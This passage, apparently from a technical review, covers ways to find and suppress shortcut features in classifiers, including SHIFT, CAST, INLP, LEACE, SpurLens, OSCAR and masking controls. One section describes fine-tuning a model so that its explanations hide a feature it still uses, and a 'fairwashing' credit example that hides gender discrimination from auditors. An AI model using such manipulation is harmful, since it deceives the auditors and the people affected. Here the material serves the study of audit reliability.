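| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 95.0% | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Workers | 11.3 | 93.4% | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 12 | 93.3% | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive messages | Nobody | 0 | 78.3% | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive messages | Workers | 12 | 77.0% | 0.303 | 0.220 |
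| Abusive messages | One annotator | 18 | 74.3% | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The workers kept features with phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which concern the occupation but also reveal the person's gender. A single annotator then disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. On the biographies, this disabled hardly any more features than the workers had, but it reduced bias much more.

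On the abusive messages, the workers' choices made the bias worse. They had kept features that responded to abuse and gender together, as in "these girls are terrible". Fine-tuning may have increased the weight of these features once others were gone, as happened with the second shortcut in Khani and Liang's example. A judge can't remove the gender signal from such a feature without also removing the abuse signal. The annotator's rule lowered the bias slightly, but F1 on the abusive class fell from 68.2% to 61.4%.

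The third experiment tested the classifiers on texts from other sources, which gives better evidence about whether the workers removed shortcuts or useful features. A classifier trained on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism had learned to recognise the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. After the workers rejected an average of about 14 of its 30 features, F1 fell from 85.3% to 82.8% on newsgroup posts but rose from 73.1% to 79.9% on religious and atheist web pages, where those names do not help. This is the pattern to expect when people correctly identify features that are predictive only in the training dataset.

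The gains were much smaller for a classifier of clothing reviews, which had no obvious artefacts. Workers rejected six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old son loves this". F1 fell by 0.6 points on clothing reviews but rose by 0.6 on music reviews and by 0.4 on reviews of mixed products.

### Separating gender from profession

A sparse autoencoder may be able to separate features that a network has mixed together. It is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary, and these directions tend to have narrower meanings than the model's individual units (neurons). It splits an activation vector x into

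x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where vᵢ is a dictionary direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations fᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these dictionaries in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender.

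The researchers estimated how much the classifier's performance depended on each dictionary feature and found 67 that mattered. For each one, they read passages that activated it and looked at which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, for example because a feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They then set those 55 features to zero inside the language model. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies.

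The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means no overall dependence on gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
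| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 dictionary features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to each of 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them. They therefore used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender predictions. Even with this advantage, the neuron version did much worse.

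When people chose which dictionary features to remove, profession accuracy matched the result of choosing them with gender labels, and worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher. Choosing features by their effect on gender predictions may remove some that also carry information about profession, which a person reading the passages would keep.

Retraining didn't bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every training label, because the rejected features stayed off and only the linear classifier changed.

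In this study, the researchers judged the features themselves. They had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. Gender and profession also have fairly distinct vocabularies. In a separate test, raters from a community of machine-learning researchers scored the dictionary features from this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. They judged whether a feature was understandable, not whether it was relevant.

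Some influences on the classifier may also lie outside the dictionary, where a person judging its features can't see them. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis of this classifier with a general dictionary and a specialised one, and also marks error terms that affect the prediction but correspond to no dictionary feature.

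### Removing features while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes the chosen directions while the language model is being fine-tuned. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) describe it as a way to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias. They developed a related method, CAST, for hospital notes, where templates, separators and section headings can become shortcuts.

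CAST freezes the lower layers of a language model and subtracts the flagged features from their output:

h̃ = h − Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ

Here h is the activation at one word, zⱼ is the strength of flagged feature j, and wⱼ is its direction. The upper layers learn from h̃ and still receive it after training. Subtracting the flagged features preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Mu and Chen value this because some of what is preserved may be clinical information.

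Any part of an artefact that the autoencoder missed also remains after the subtraction, and further training can amplify it. In the two-cue example, suppose the subtraction removes 90% of S. Least squares then gives the remaining 0.1S a weight of 6.7 instead of 0.67, and every prediction stays the same. SHIFT's retraining result suggests that this need not happen in practice, but a large reduction in a feature's strength doesn't guarantee a large reduction in its use.

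In CAST, a language model judges each feature. It reads the passages that activate the feature most, describes what they have in common, labels the feature as relevant or as an artefact, and suggests medical keywords. The software looks these keywords up in ICD-10, a catalogue of diagnosis codes, so that the model can only assign codes that exist. This lookup doesn't test whether the relevance label is correct. CAST then suppresses every feature labelled as an artefact, however weak its effect.

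Mu and Chen tested CAST on 49,832 intensive-care discharge notes, using it to predict whether the patient died within 30 days of leaving hospital, as about 1,830 did. They report that CAST outperformed ordinary fine-tuning of the same language models. The test notes came from the same database as the training notes and probably share the same templates, so removing a shortcut should by itself have lowered the score. The improvement may therefore mean that many of the suppressed features were noise, and it doesn't show that the classifier would do better at another hospital.

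### When a probe chooses the direction

Engineers can also choose a concept such as gender, label examples for it, and train a probing classifier to find it in the model's activations. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) then removes the direction the probe found and repeats the process, much as Joshi and colleagues did with exclamation marks and word overlap. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe can also use features of the main task, even when the concept's own features are enough to identify it perfectly.

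Suppose, for example, that a model represents each person by a profession feature m, which is positive for nurses and negative for professors, and a gender feature p, which is positive for women and negative for men. The profession classifier uses only the sign of m, so it does not use the gender feature and needs no correction. The last two columns of the table show m after one round of INLP and after LEACE, a later method.

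| Group | Share | m | p | m after INLP | m after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 2 | −3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Female professors | 10% | −2 | 3 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Male professors | 40% | −2 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

A probe could identify everyone's gender from the sign of p alone. But Kumar and colleagues analyse classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. A probe that uses only p has a margin of 1, because the female nurses and male professors are that close to the boundary. A probe that uses m + 2p has a margin of 1.79, because profession helps to separate those two groups. The margin-maximising probe therefore uses profession even though it doesn't need to.

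Removing the probe's direction replaces m with 0.8m − 0.4p, so the profession score now depends on gender, which it did not before. The score keeps the correct sign for all four groups, but may not for people with weaker evidence. For example, if two nurses both have m = 0.4, a man with p = −1 now scores 0.72 and a woman with p = 1 scores −0.08, so the classifier calls her a professor. This round also puts everyone on a single line, so if a second probe finds any trace of gender on that line, removing it deletes the whole representation.

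Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on language models by applying it to classifiers that didn't need it. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept couldn't help it predict the label. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when length and label were more strongly correlated.

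On sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the researchers removed the concept of whether negation words were present. Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with the label. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy ended below 60% when the concept was correlated with the label.

Stopping early, when accuracy first drops, can still leave a classifier that relies more on the concept being removed than the original did. When length and label agreed in 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh round of removal. By then, changing the sentence length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had in the original classifier.

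Adversarial removal, which trains a model so that a second classifier can't predict the concept, also failed. It only partly reduced the model's reliance on negation and had no significant effect on the Twitter datasets.

These results may also provide another explanation for part of the drop in accuracy that Joshi and colleagues saw after removing word overlap. If the probe for overlap had also learned other features of the task, removing those would have caused some of the drop. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that any removal method doesn't make a clean classifier start using the concept.

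### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces the repeated probes with a single formula. *LEACE* (2023) gives its simplest version, for cases where the concept label is known for every example:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

X holds the features and Z the concept, Σ_XZ is the covariance between them, Σ_ZZ is the variance of Z, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. The formula subtracts whatever a linear regression on the concept would predict. With two genders, it subtracts from each person's features the difference between their gender's average and the overall average. The average woman in the table has m = 1.2 and p = 1.4, and the average man has −1.2 and −1.4, so a female nurse moves from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.4). The standard version gives the same values here, but it estimates the correction from the features themselves, so it needs no gender labels at test time.

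After LEACE, the two genders have the same average on every feature, so the features no longer covary with gender. This property, called linear guardedness, means that no linear probe for gender can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for standard losses. LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the features. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, so it can't destroy a large representation over repeated rounds as INLP can.

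However, the table shows three gaps in the guarantee. LEACE changed the profession feature, although that feature had never measured gender. Gender is also still easy to read from the score within each profession; for example, female nurses now score 0.8 and male nurses 3.2. Finally, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. A woman picked at random from the table scores higher than a randomly picked man 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

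A variant called SPLINCE aims to protect the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as LEACE's constraint plus a requirement to preserve the covariance between the features and the task label. In this small example, the added requirement only stretches the scores, to 1.25 for female nurses and 5 for male nurses, and gender can still be read from the scores within each profession.

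Most nurses in the data are women, so even a perfect profession feature predicts gender, and a method that removes every linear trace of gender has to alter that feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers a constraint that applies within each task class. In the example, male and female nurses have the same m, so this constraint would leave m alone and equalise only p.

That solution requires male nurses and female professors in the training data, and Marks and colleagues had neither. The gender and profession labels in their training set are identical, so using LEACE to erase gender would also erase all linear information about profession. The labels can't show which features to keep, so people judged that instead.

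### Language models as judges

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used GPT-4 to find shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 lists objects and backgrounds that often appear with a class, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Each candidate then has to pass four questions:

- Can the feature exist without the class? (Yes)
- Is the feature part of the class? (No)
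- Do all or almost all instances of the feature have the class? (No)
- Do all or almost all instances of the class have the feature? (No)

The researchers use further questions to remove features that are hard to see or easily confused with the object. An object detector then ranks images by how clearly they show each remaining feature, and the researchers compare a model's accuracy on the highest- and lowest-ranked images. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, recognised 88.0% of objects in one collection when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

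SpurLens only diagnoses models. Masking every feature that passed the four questions would remove much useful evidence. The questions exempt features that are part of the class or nearly always accompany it, but most evidence only makes a class more likely. A pacemaker isn't part of an enlarged heart, and each can occur without the other, so it would count as spurious even if it helped to identify enlarged hearts in every hospital. Most symptoms of a disease would count as spurious for the same reason.

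The word "excellent" can appear in a negative review, and many positive reviews don't contain it, so judges answering the questions could reject it too. They could reject negation for the same reason.

The questions can also miss strong shortcuts. The instructions to GPT-4 give trains and railroads as an example of inseparable objects, so the filter would drop railroads from the list even if a model failed to recognise trains without them. Every patch in the skin archive appears beside a benign lesion, so a judge who looked only at the archive would answer "yes" to the third question and not flag the patch. A judge relying on general knowledge would probably answer "no" and flag it. But general knowledge didn't help language models name the artificial shortcut in UrbanCars.

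Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-4's proposed features with those of two other language models, and found that between 42% and 52% of the other models' features closely matched one of GPT-4's. When human annotators judged whether a feature was present in an image, they agreed with the object detector in 93% of cases on one image collection and 90% on the other. Neither check shows whether the features are irrelevant, and the language models may agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions.

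Naming a shortcut isn't enough to stop a model from using it. When the researchers told three models which cue to ignore, the accuracy gap between images with and without the cue narrowed from 10.4 to 9.6 points for Llama-3.2 and widened slightly for the other two.

### Checking a suspicion through training examples

All these judges work from descriptions of features. Influence tuning approaches a suspicion through the training examples instead. The idea behind influence scores is that learning from one example changes the model's error on others. For a small training step of size η on example i, the change in the loss on example t is approximately

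−η · ∇loss(i) · ∇loss(t)

where both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. If the product of the gradients is large and positive, learning from example i makes the model more accurate on example t.

An engineer who suspects that the newsgroup classifier relies on the name "Keith" could take a post containing the name and find the training posts that most influenced the classifier's prediction for it. If those posts share the name but discuss a different topic, the suspicion becomes more plausible. The engineer still has to work out what the influential posts have in common, but doesn't have to trust a word cloud or a heatmap.

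This is harder when the shortcut and the label always coincide. In Marks and colleagues' training set, every professor is a man, so the training examples that support a prediction of "professor" are all biographies of men, whether or not the classifier uses gender.

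## Control experiments on the audit and on the masks

The loop depends on two assumptions: that an attribution shows which features the classifier uses, and that any improvement comes from suppressing those particular features rather than from extra training or from hiding part of the input. Researchers have tested both assumptions with control experiments, and neither holds in general.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

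In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the shortcut before they looked at a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added an artefact to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

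To confirm that a network used the artefact, they computed a spurious score. They added the artefact to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the affected class, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the artefact, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every class and artefact counted as normal. The score requires no explanation method, only a way to insert the artefact.

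They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. On their measure of visual similarity, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the similarity for images with the hospital tag. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that produces sharper maps.

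| Attribution method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag nearly as strongly when the network didn't rely on it as when it did. On the dog photographs, input gradients matched the ideal map better for the normal network. Some of the similarity may come from blank areas that both maps share, but an auditor who flags the tag because it is highlighted will often raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

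An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may also inspect only images without one. On such hand X-rays, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an auditor. The lower scores do indicate a difference on their own scale, but it has little practical use because an auditor normally has only one network, with no unaffected one to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

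The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept activation vector. It detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when the auditor tested for those concepts. Rankings of influential training examples had the same limitation, because the auditor had to choose a test image that contained the artefact.

In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three explanation types but no warning about shortcuts. With a warning, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. One of the explanation types, rankings of training examples, made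 people equally doubtful about the normal classifier.

Explanations therefore seem more useful for confirming a suspected spurious feature than for finding one that nobody suspected. They do sometimes reveal an unsuspected feature, such as the lead marker in the hand X-rays, but one of the two audit methods missed that marker too.

### Audits that compare three networks

A quantitative audit can replace the inspection of single heatmaps if the auditor already has a suspect. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced one called OSCAR. It uses three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender. The procedure has four steps:

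1. Compute a heatmap from each network for every test image.
2. Divide the heatmaps into regions and rank the regions by average attribution.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Regress the rankings of the audited network and the attribute network on the reference ranking, and correlate what is left over.

The result is a partial correlation,

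ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute)

where each e is the part of a ranking that the reference ranking doesn't predict. A high value means that the audited network and the gender network favour the same regions for reasons that the task doesn't explain. Multiplying the two standardised residuals for a region gives that region's contribution to ρ, and these products form a map of the suspected shortcut.

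The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs and sex in CheXpert, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. When 99.5% of the CelebA and CheXpert training images followed the shortcut, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they added exceptions, ρ fell and worst-group accuracy rose, so ρ tracks the strength of the shortcut. A linear probe, which is a simpler test, did not track it. The probe recovered gender from the CelebA ResNet-50's features almost perfectly whether the training data were biased or balanced, because a network can represent gender without using it to predict hair colour.

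OSCAR doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody suspects, because the auditor must name the attribute and have labels for it. The reference network also requires balanced training data, and anyone with such data could deploy that network instead.

To test the maps, the researchers used them to correct the audited network without retraining. They scaled its last feature maps down in regions that matched the gender network and up in regions that matched the reference network. As a control, they moved each map's values to distant positions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

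| Data and network | Uncorrected | OSCAR map | Displaced map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

On the CelebA ResNet-50, the gain depended entirely on the position of the correction. On InceptionV3, displaced maps produced almost half the gain of correct ones, although their results varied widely. In the last row, the correct map beat the displaced one by 7 points but still left the network slightly worse than it was before correction. A correction can beat a random control just by doing less damage, so the comparison should also include the uncorrected network.

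### Masking the flagged regions at test time

One ranking for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that occur only in some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the partial correlation separately for each image and groups the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns. Of the ten images most typical of one CelebA pattern, nine showed men, eight showed blond hair, and the network misclassified nine.

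This study includes a direct test of masking on five datasets, with two networks each. The researchers divided each image into 256 cells and blacked out or otherwise masked 32 of them. They chose either the cells that contributed most to the shortcut correlation, those that contributed most to the equivalent correlation with the reference network (task cells), or random cells. The table shows the change in the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

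| Data and network | Gap before masking | Shortcut cells masked | Task cells masked | Random cells masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| CelebA, transformer | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| CheXpert, transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Waterbirds, transformer | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
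| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Camelyon17, transformer | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| ISIC, transformer | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Masking the shortcut cells narrowed the gap in only three of the ten cases. Random masks did equally well in one of these, and masking the task cells did equally well in another. Only the CheXpert transformer gives clear evidence that masking the right region helped.

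The shortcut masks beat the random ones in eight cases, but the comparison favours the shortcut masks. The researchers kept them away from the highest-scoring task cells, while the random masks only had to avoid the shortcut cells and so could cover the bird. The maps may also explain some of the weak results. The product of two residuals is positive when both are negative, so a region that both networks rank lower than expected can count as part of the shortcut, and hiding it is unlikely to change much.

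Working on the internal features instead of the pixels gave better results. Suppressing shortcut regions while amplifying task regions narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and raised accuracy slightly. Shuffled maps had little effect or widened the gap, but the shuffled version only suppressed regions, so it isn't an exact control for the combined method.

They also repeated this correction five times, recomputing the maps each time, as a version of the loop without training. On Camelyon17, the transformer's gap reduction rose from 3.1 to 6.6 points, while the average shortcut correlation fell only from 0.058 to 0.051. With separate maps for each CelebA image, the correlation fell from 0.112 to −0.024, but the gap reduction shrank from 3.1 to 1.1 points. An engineer who used the correlation as a stopping rule would have kept repeating the correction on CelebA while its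 benefit shrank.

### Changing the explanation instead of the classifier

The mismatch between explanations and behaviour can be worse when the explanation is part of the training objective. In the two-cue example, the spurious cue S is always −1 or +1. Suppose the classifier replaces 0.67 × S with a step function that equals −0.67 when S is negative and +0.67 when S is positive. Its predictions don't change, so it still follows S. But the step function is flat at −1 and +1, so the gradient with respect to S is zero for every example, and so is the gradient penalty.

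Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, produced this kind of change on purpose in large image networks. They fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet networks with the objective

L = classification error + λ · penalty on the explanation

which has the same form as the objectives used for down-weighting. One of their penalties adds up the attribution on the pixels that originally scored highest:

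(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Pᵢ} |hᵢⱼ|

Here hᵢⱼ is the attribution of pixel j in image i, and Pᵢ is the set of pixels that scored highest before fine-tuning. If someone had flagged those pixels as spurious, this would be an ordinary correction penalty.

With Grad-CAM as the explanation, the manipulation succeeded on 96% to almost 100% of test images, by a threshold that Heo and colleagues set. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points. To test whether the networks had stopped using the original pixels, they perturbed regions of the image in order of importance. On the manipulated DenseNet-121, perturbing regions in the old heatmap's order damaged the prediction as much as it did on the original network. Using the new heatmap's order did less damage than a random order. The network's reliance on the original pixels had hardly changed, although the heatmap had.

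A second explanation method often exposes the manipulation, but not reliably. When the researchers trained networks so that Grad-CAM would not highlight their most important pixels, the manipulation also worked against LRP on 2% to 31% of images and against simple gradients on less than 4%. But training against LRP also worked against Grad-CAM on 32% to 62% of images. Another manipulation, which moved DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM heatmap to the image's frame, affected simple gradients even more often than Grad-CAM.

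*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proved that such manipulation is possible for any classifier under mild conditions. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Training determines what the classifier does on that part, but a gradient also depends on directions that lead out of it, which the training data do not constrain.

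Suppose the images vary in d directions within a space of D dimensions. For any classifier and any target explanation, the theorem says that another classifier exists with identical outputs on the data and an explanation whose mean squared error from the target is at most

d / D

on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If such photographs varied in 1,000 directions, the error would be below 0.007.

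Their credit example needs only three features. A bank's classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so its gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid, which are always 0.4 times income, and adds

1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. The gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender looks irrelevant.

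Both studies deliberately manipulated classifiers, and ordinary fine-tuning does not necessarily have the same effect. The earlier results with digit swatches and with text inserted into melanoma photographs suggest that it sometimes does. A network can lower a penalty either by no longer using the feature or by using it in a way the penalty does not measure, and training favors the second more strongly when the feature predicts the training labels well.

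Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, accept that attributions are an unreliable training signal and try to make them more reliable during the same training. Their objective penalises reliance on shortcuts and rewards robust explanations. They report 20% fewer misclassifications at test time than the best earlier methods. This approach could help with the step function, whose gradient is zero at the examples but not between them, because a penalty that also covers nearby inputs is more likely to reach the nonzero gradient. Those inputs must be far enough from the examples, since an input close to S = 1 is still on the flat part of the step.

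Their evidence is also the right kind because it is about errors, not heatmaps. A re-audit that repeats the attribution method used in training mostly measures whether the optimisation worked. It needs a behavioural test, such as Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score before and after fine-tuning, or at least an explanation method that was not used in training. The behavioural test is stronger, and it also avoids wrongly rejecting a successful correction such as augmentive ClArC on EfficientNet, which improved behaviour without lowering attribution.

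### When random guidance works as well as human guidance

A behavioural improvement still doesn't show that the engineer suppressed the right features. Robik Shrestha, Kushal Kafle and Christopher Kanan demonstrated this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). In visual question answering (VQA), a network answers a question about a photograph. Networks often guess from the question alone, for instance answering "yellow" whenever asked the colour of a banana. The VQA-CP v2 benchmark exposes such guessing because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

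Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this benchmark by using image regions that people had marked as relevant. Shrestha and colleagues kept the training procedures but replaced these regions with irrelevant or random ones. Accuracy rose from about 40% to about 48% with the human-marked regions, and by about the same amount with the irrelevant or random ones.

They attribute the gain to regularisation, in which the extra objective made it harder for the network to fit the training answers closely. Training accuracy fell, and as a result the network relied less on the language habits. To test this, they trained with a simpler penalty that uses no image annotations, and the results came close to the best published ones.

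The result is less surprising given that the shortcut was in the question and the guidance concerned the photograph, so no choice of image region could have covered it. The random-guidance control revealed this. A comparison with standard training alone would have suggested that human guidance worked.

### Better heatmaps without better generalisation

Joseph Viviano and colleagues examined the link between heatmaps and generalisation in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021). They compared several methods that train a network to ignore everything outside the relevant region of a medical image, which experts had outlined. One method penalises differences between the network's activations for the full image and for a copy with everything outside that region masked. Another is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

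These methods improved performance when the test data differed from the training data. But how well the network generalised did not correspond strongly to how far a method moved the attributions into the experts' region, and convincing heatmaps were neither necessary nor sufficient for a benefit.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, a scanner's contrast and noise affect the lungs as much as the corners of an X-ray, so a network that attends only to the lungs can still identify the hospital and use it as a shortcut.

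The 2026 masking results fit this explanation. The suspected shortcut in Camelyon17 is the medical centre, whose staining and scanner affect the whole image. Masking the flagged cells widened the gap by 8 to 10 points, more than random masks did. Achara and colleagues give the same reason for suppression's unreliable results on Camelyon17 and ISIC.

### How localised and how dominant the shortcut is

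Other experiments clearly favour targeted masks. MaskTune did far better than masking random windows on digits with a misleading corner patch. The OSCAR correction worked on the CelebA ResNet-50 only when the map was in its proper position. In both cases, the shortcut occupied a limited region largely separate from the core feature. CelebA faces are aligned, and the gender cues the map highlighted were mostly in the lower face, away from the hair.

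The CelebA and CheXpert networks in the OSCAR experiments trained on equally biased data, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The correction gained 54 and 21 points on the two CelebA networks. On CheXpert, where the signs of sex seem to be spread over much of the chest X-ray, it gained 4 points on one network and lost 1 on the other. Localisation therefore matters even when the shortcut is equally strong. An exact outline may not be necessary. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a few coarse bounding boxes can reduce reliance on spurious features.

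The effect of dominance is easier to see in the two-cue example. Suppose a mask sets S to 0 in a share r of the training examples and leaves the core cue C alone. The best weights then satisfy

a + 0.48(1 − r)b = 0.6

0.48a + b = 0.8

With r = 0 these are the original equations, and the classifier follows S. As r grows, the weight on C rises, and at about r = 0.77 it overtakes the weight on S. Random masks are unlikely to cover a small patch in 77% of images, so targeted masks should work better.

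If S agreed with the label in 82% of examples instead of 90%, it would be only slightly better than C, and r = 0.23 would be enough. Large random masks could reach that share by chance and would then look as good as targeted ones. If S agreed in 99% of examples, it would have to be masked in every example, because even a few unmasked ones would keep the weight on S above the weight on C. The required share depends on how far the shortcut outperforms the core cue. The MaskTune patch was 99% reliable, but a digit's shape is also an excellent core cue.

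Targeted masking should therefore have its largest advantage when the shortcut is compact, separate from the core features and somewhat more predictive of the label than they are. If the shortcut is spread across the image or lies in another input, the position of the mask should matter little, and any gain probably comes from regularisation. These expectations are based on a few studies and a toy model, and nobody seems to have varied localisation and dominance independently in one experiment.

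### Minimum controls for the loop

Four controls would separate the effect of suppressing the flagged features from the alternatives.

1. Train a copy of the network with random masks of equal area. The masks should have the same shapes as the real ones, appear equally often in each class and overlap the core features to the same extent. Otherwise the real masks may win only because they miss the object. Several random draws are necessary. In the OSCAR experiment on the CelebA ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy with displaced maps had a standard deviation of 20 points, so a single draw could have made the real map look either brilliant or useless.

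2. Give the uncorrected network equal extra training, with the same number of steps, learning rate and data augmentation but no masks or penalties. Any other component of the new method belongs in this version too, such as the adversarial training in the LIME-guided defence, which lacks this ablation.

3. Tune the standard baseline as carefully as the corrected network, using the same validation labels. In the tumour experiment of Asaad and colleagues, merely choosing the standard model by worst-group accuracy gained more than the correction did. Achara and colleagues tuned the strength of the OSCAR correction on three quarters of a balanced test set and evaluated it on the rest, rotating the parts. A fair competitor could use those same labelled images to retrain the last layer.

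4. Test on held-out data in which the flagged cue is informative, preferably from another source. The balanced test sets in both OSCAR studies make gender useless for predicting hair colour, so a network loses nothing there by ignoring it. If a flagged cue is useful elsewhere too, as pacemakers may be for enlarged hearts, a balanced test set would conceal the loss.
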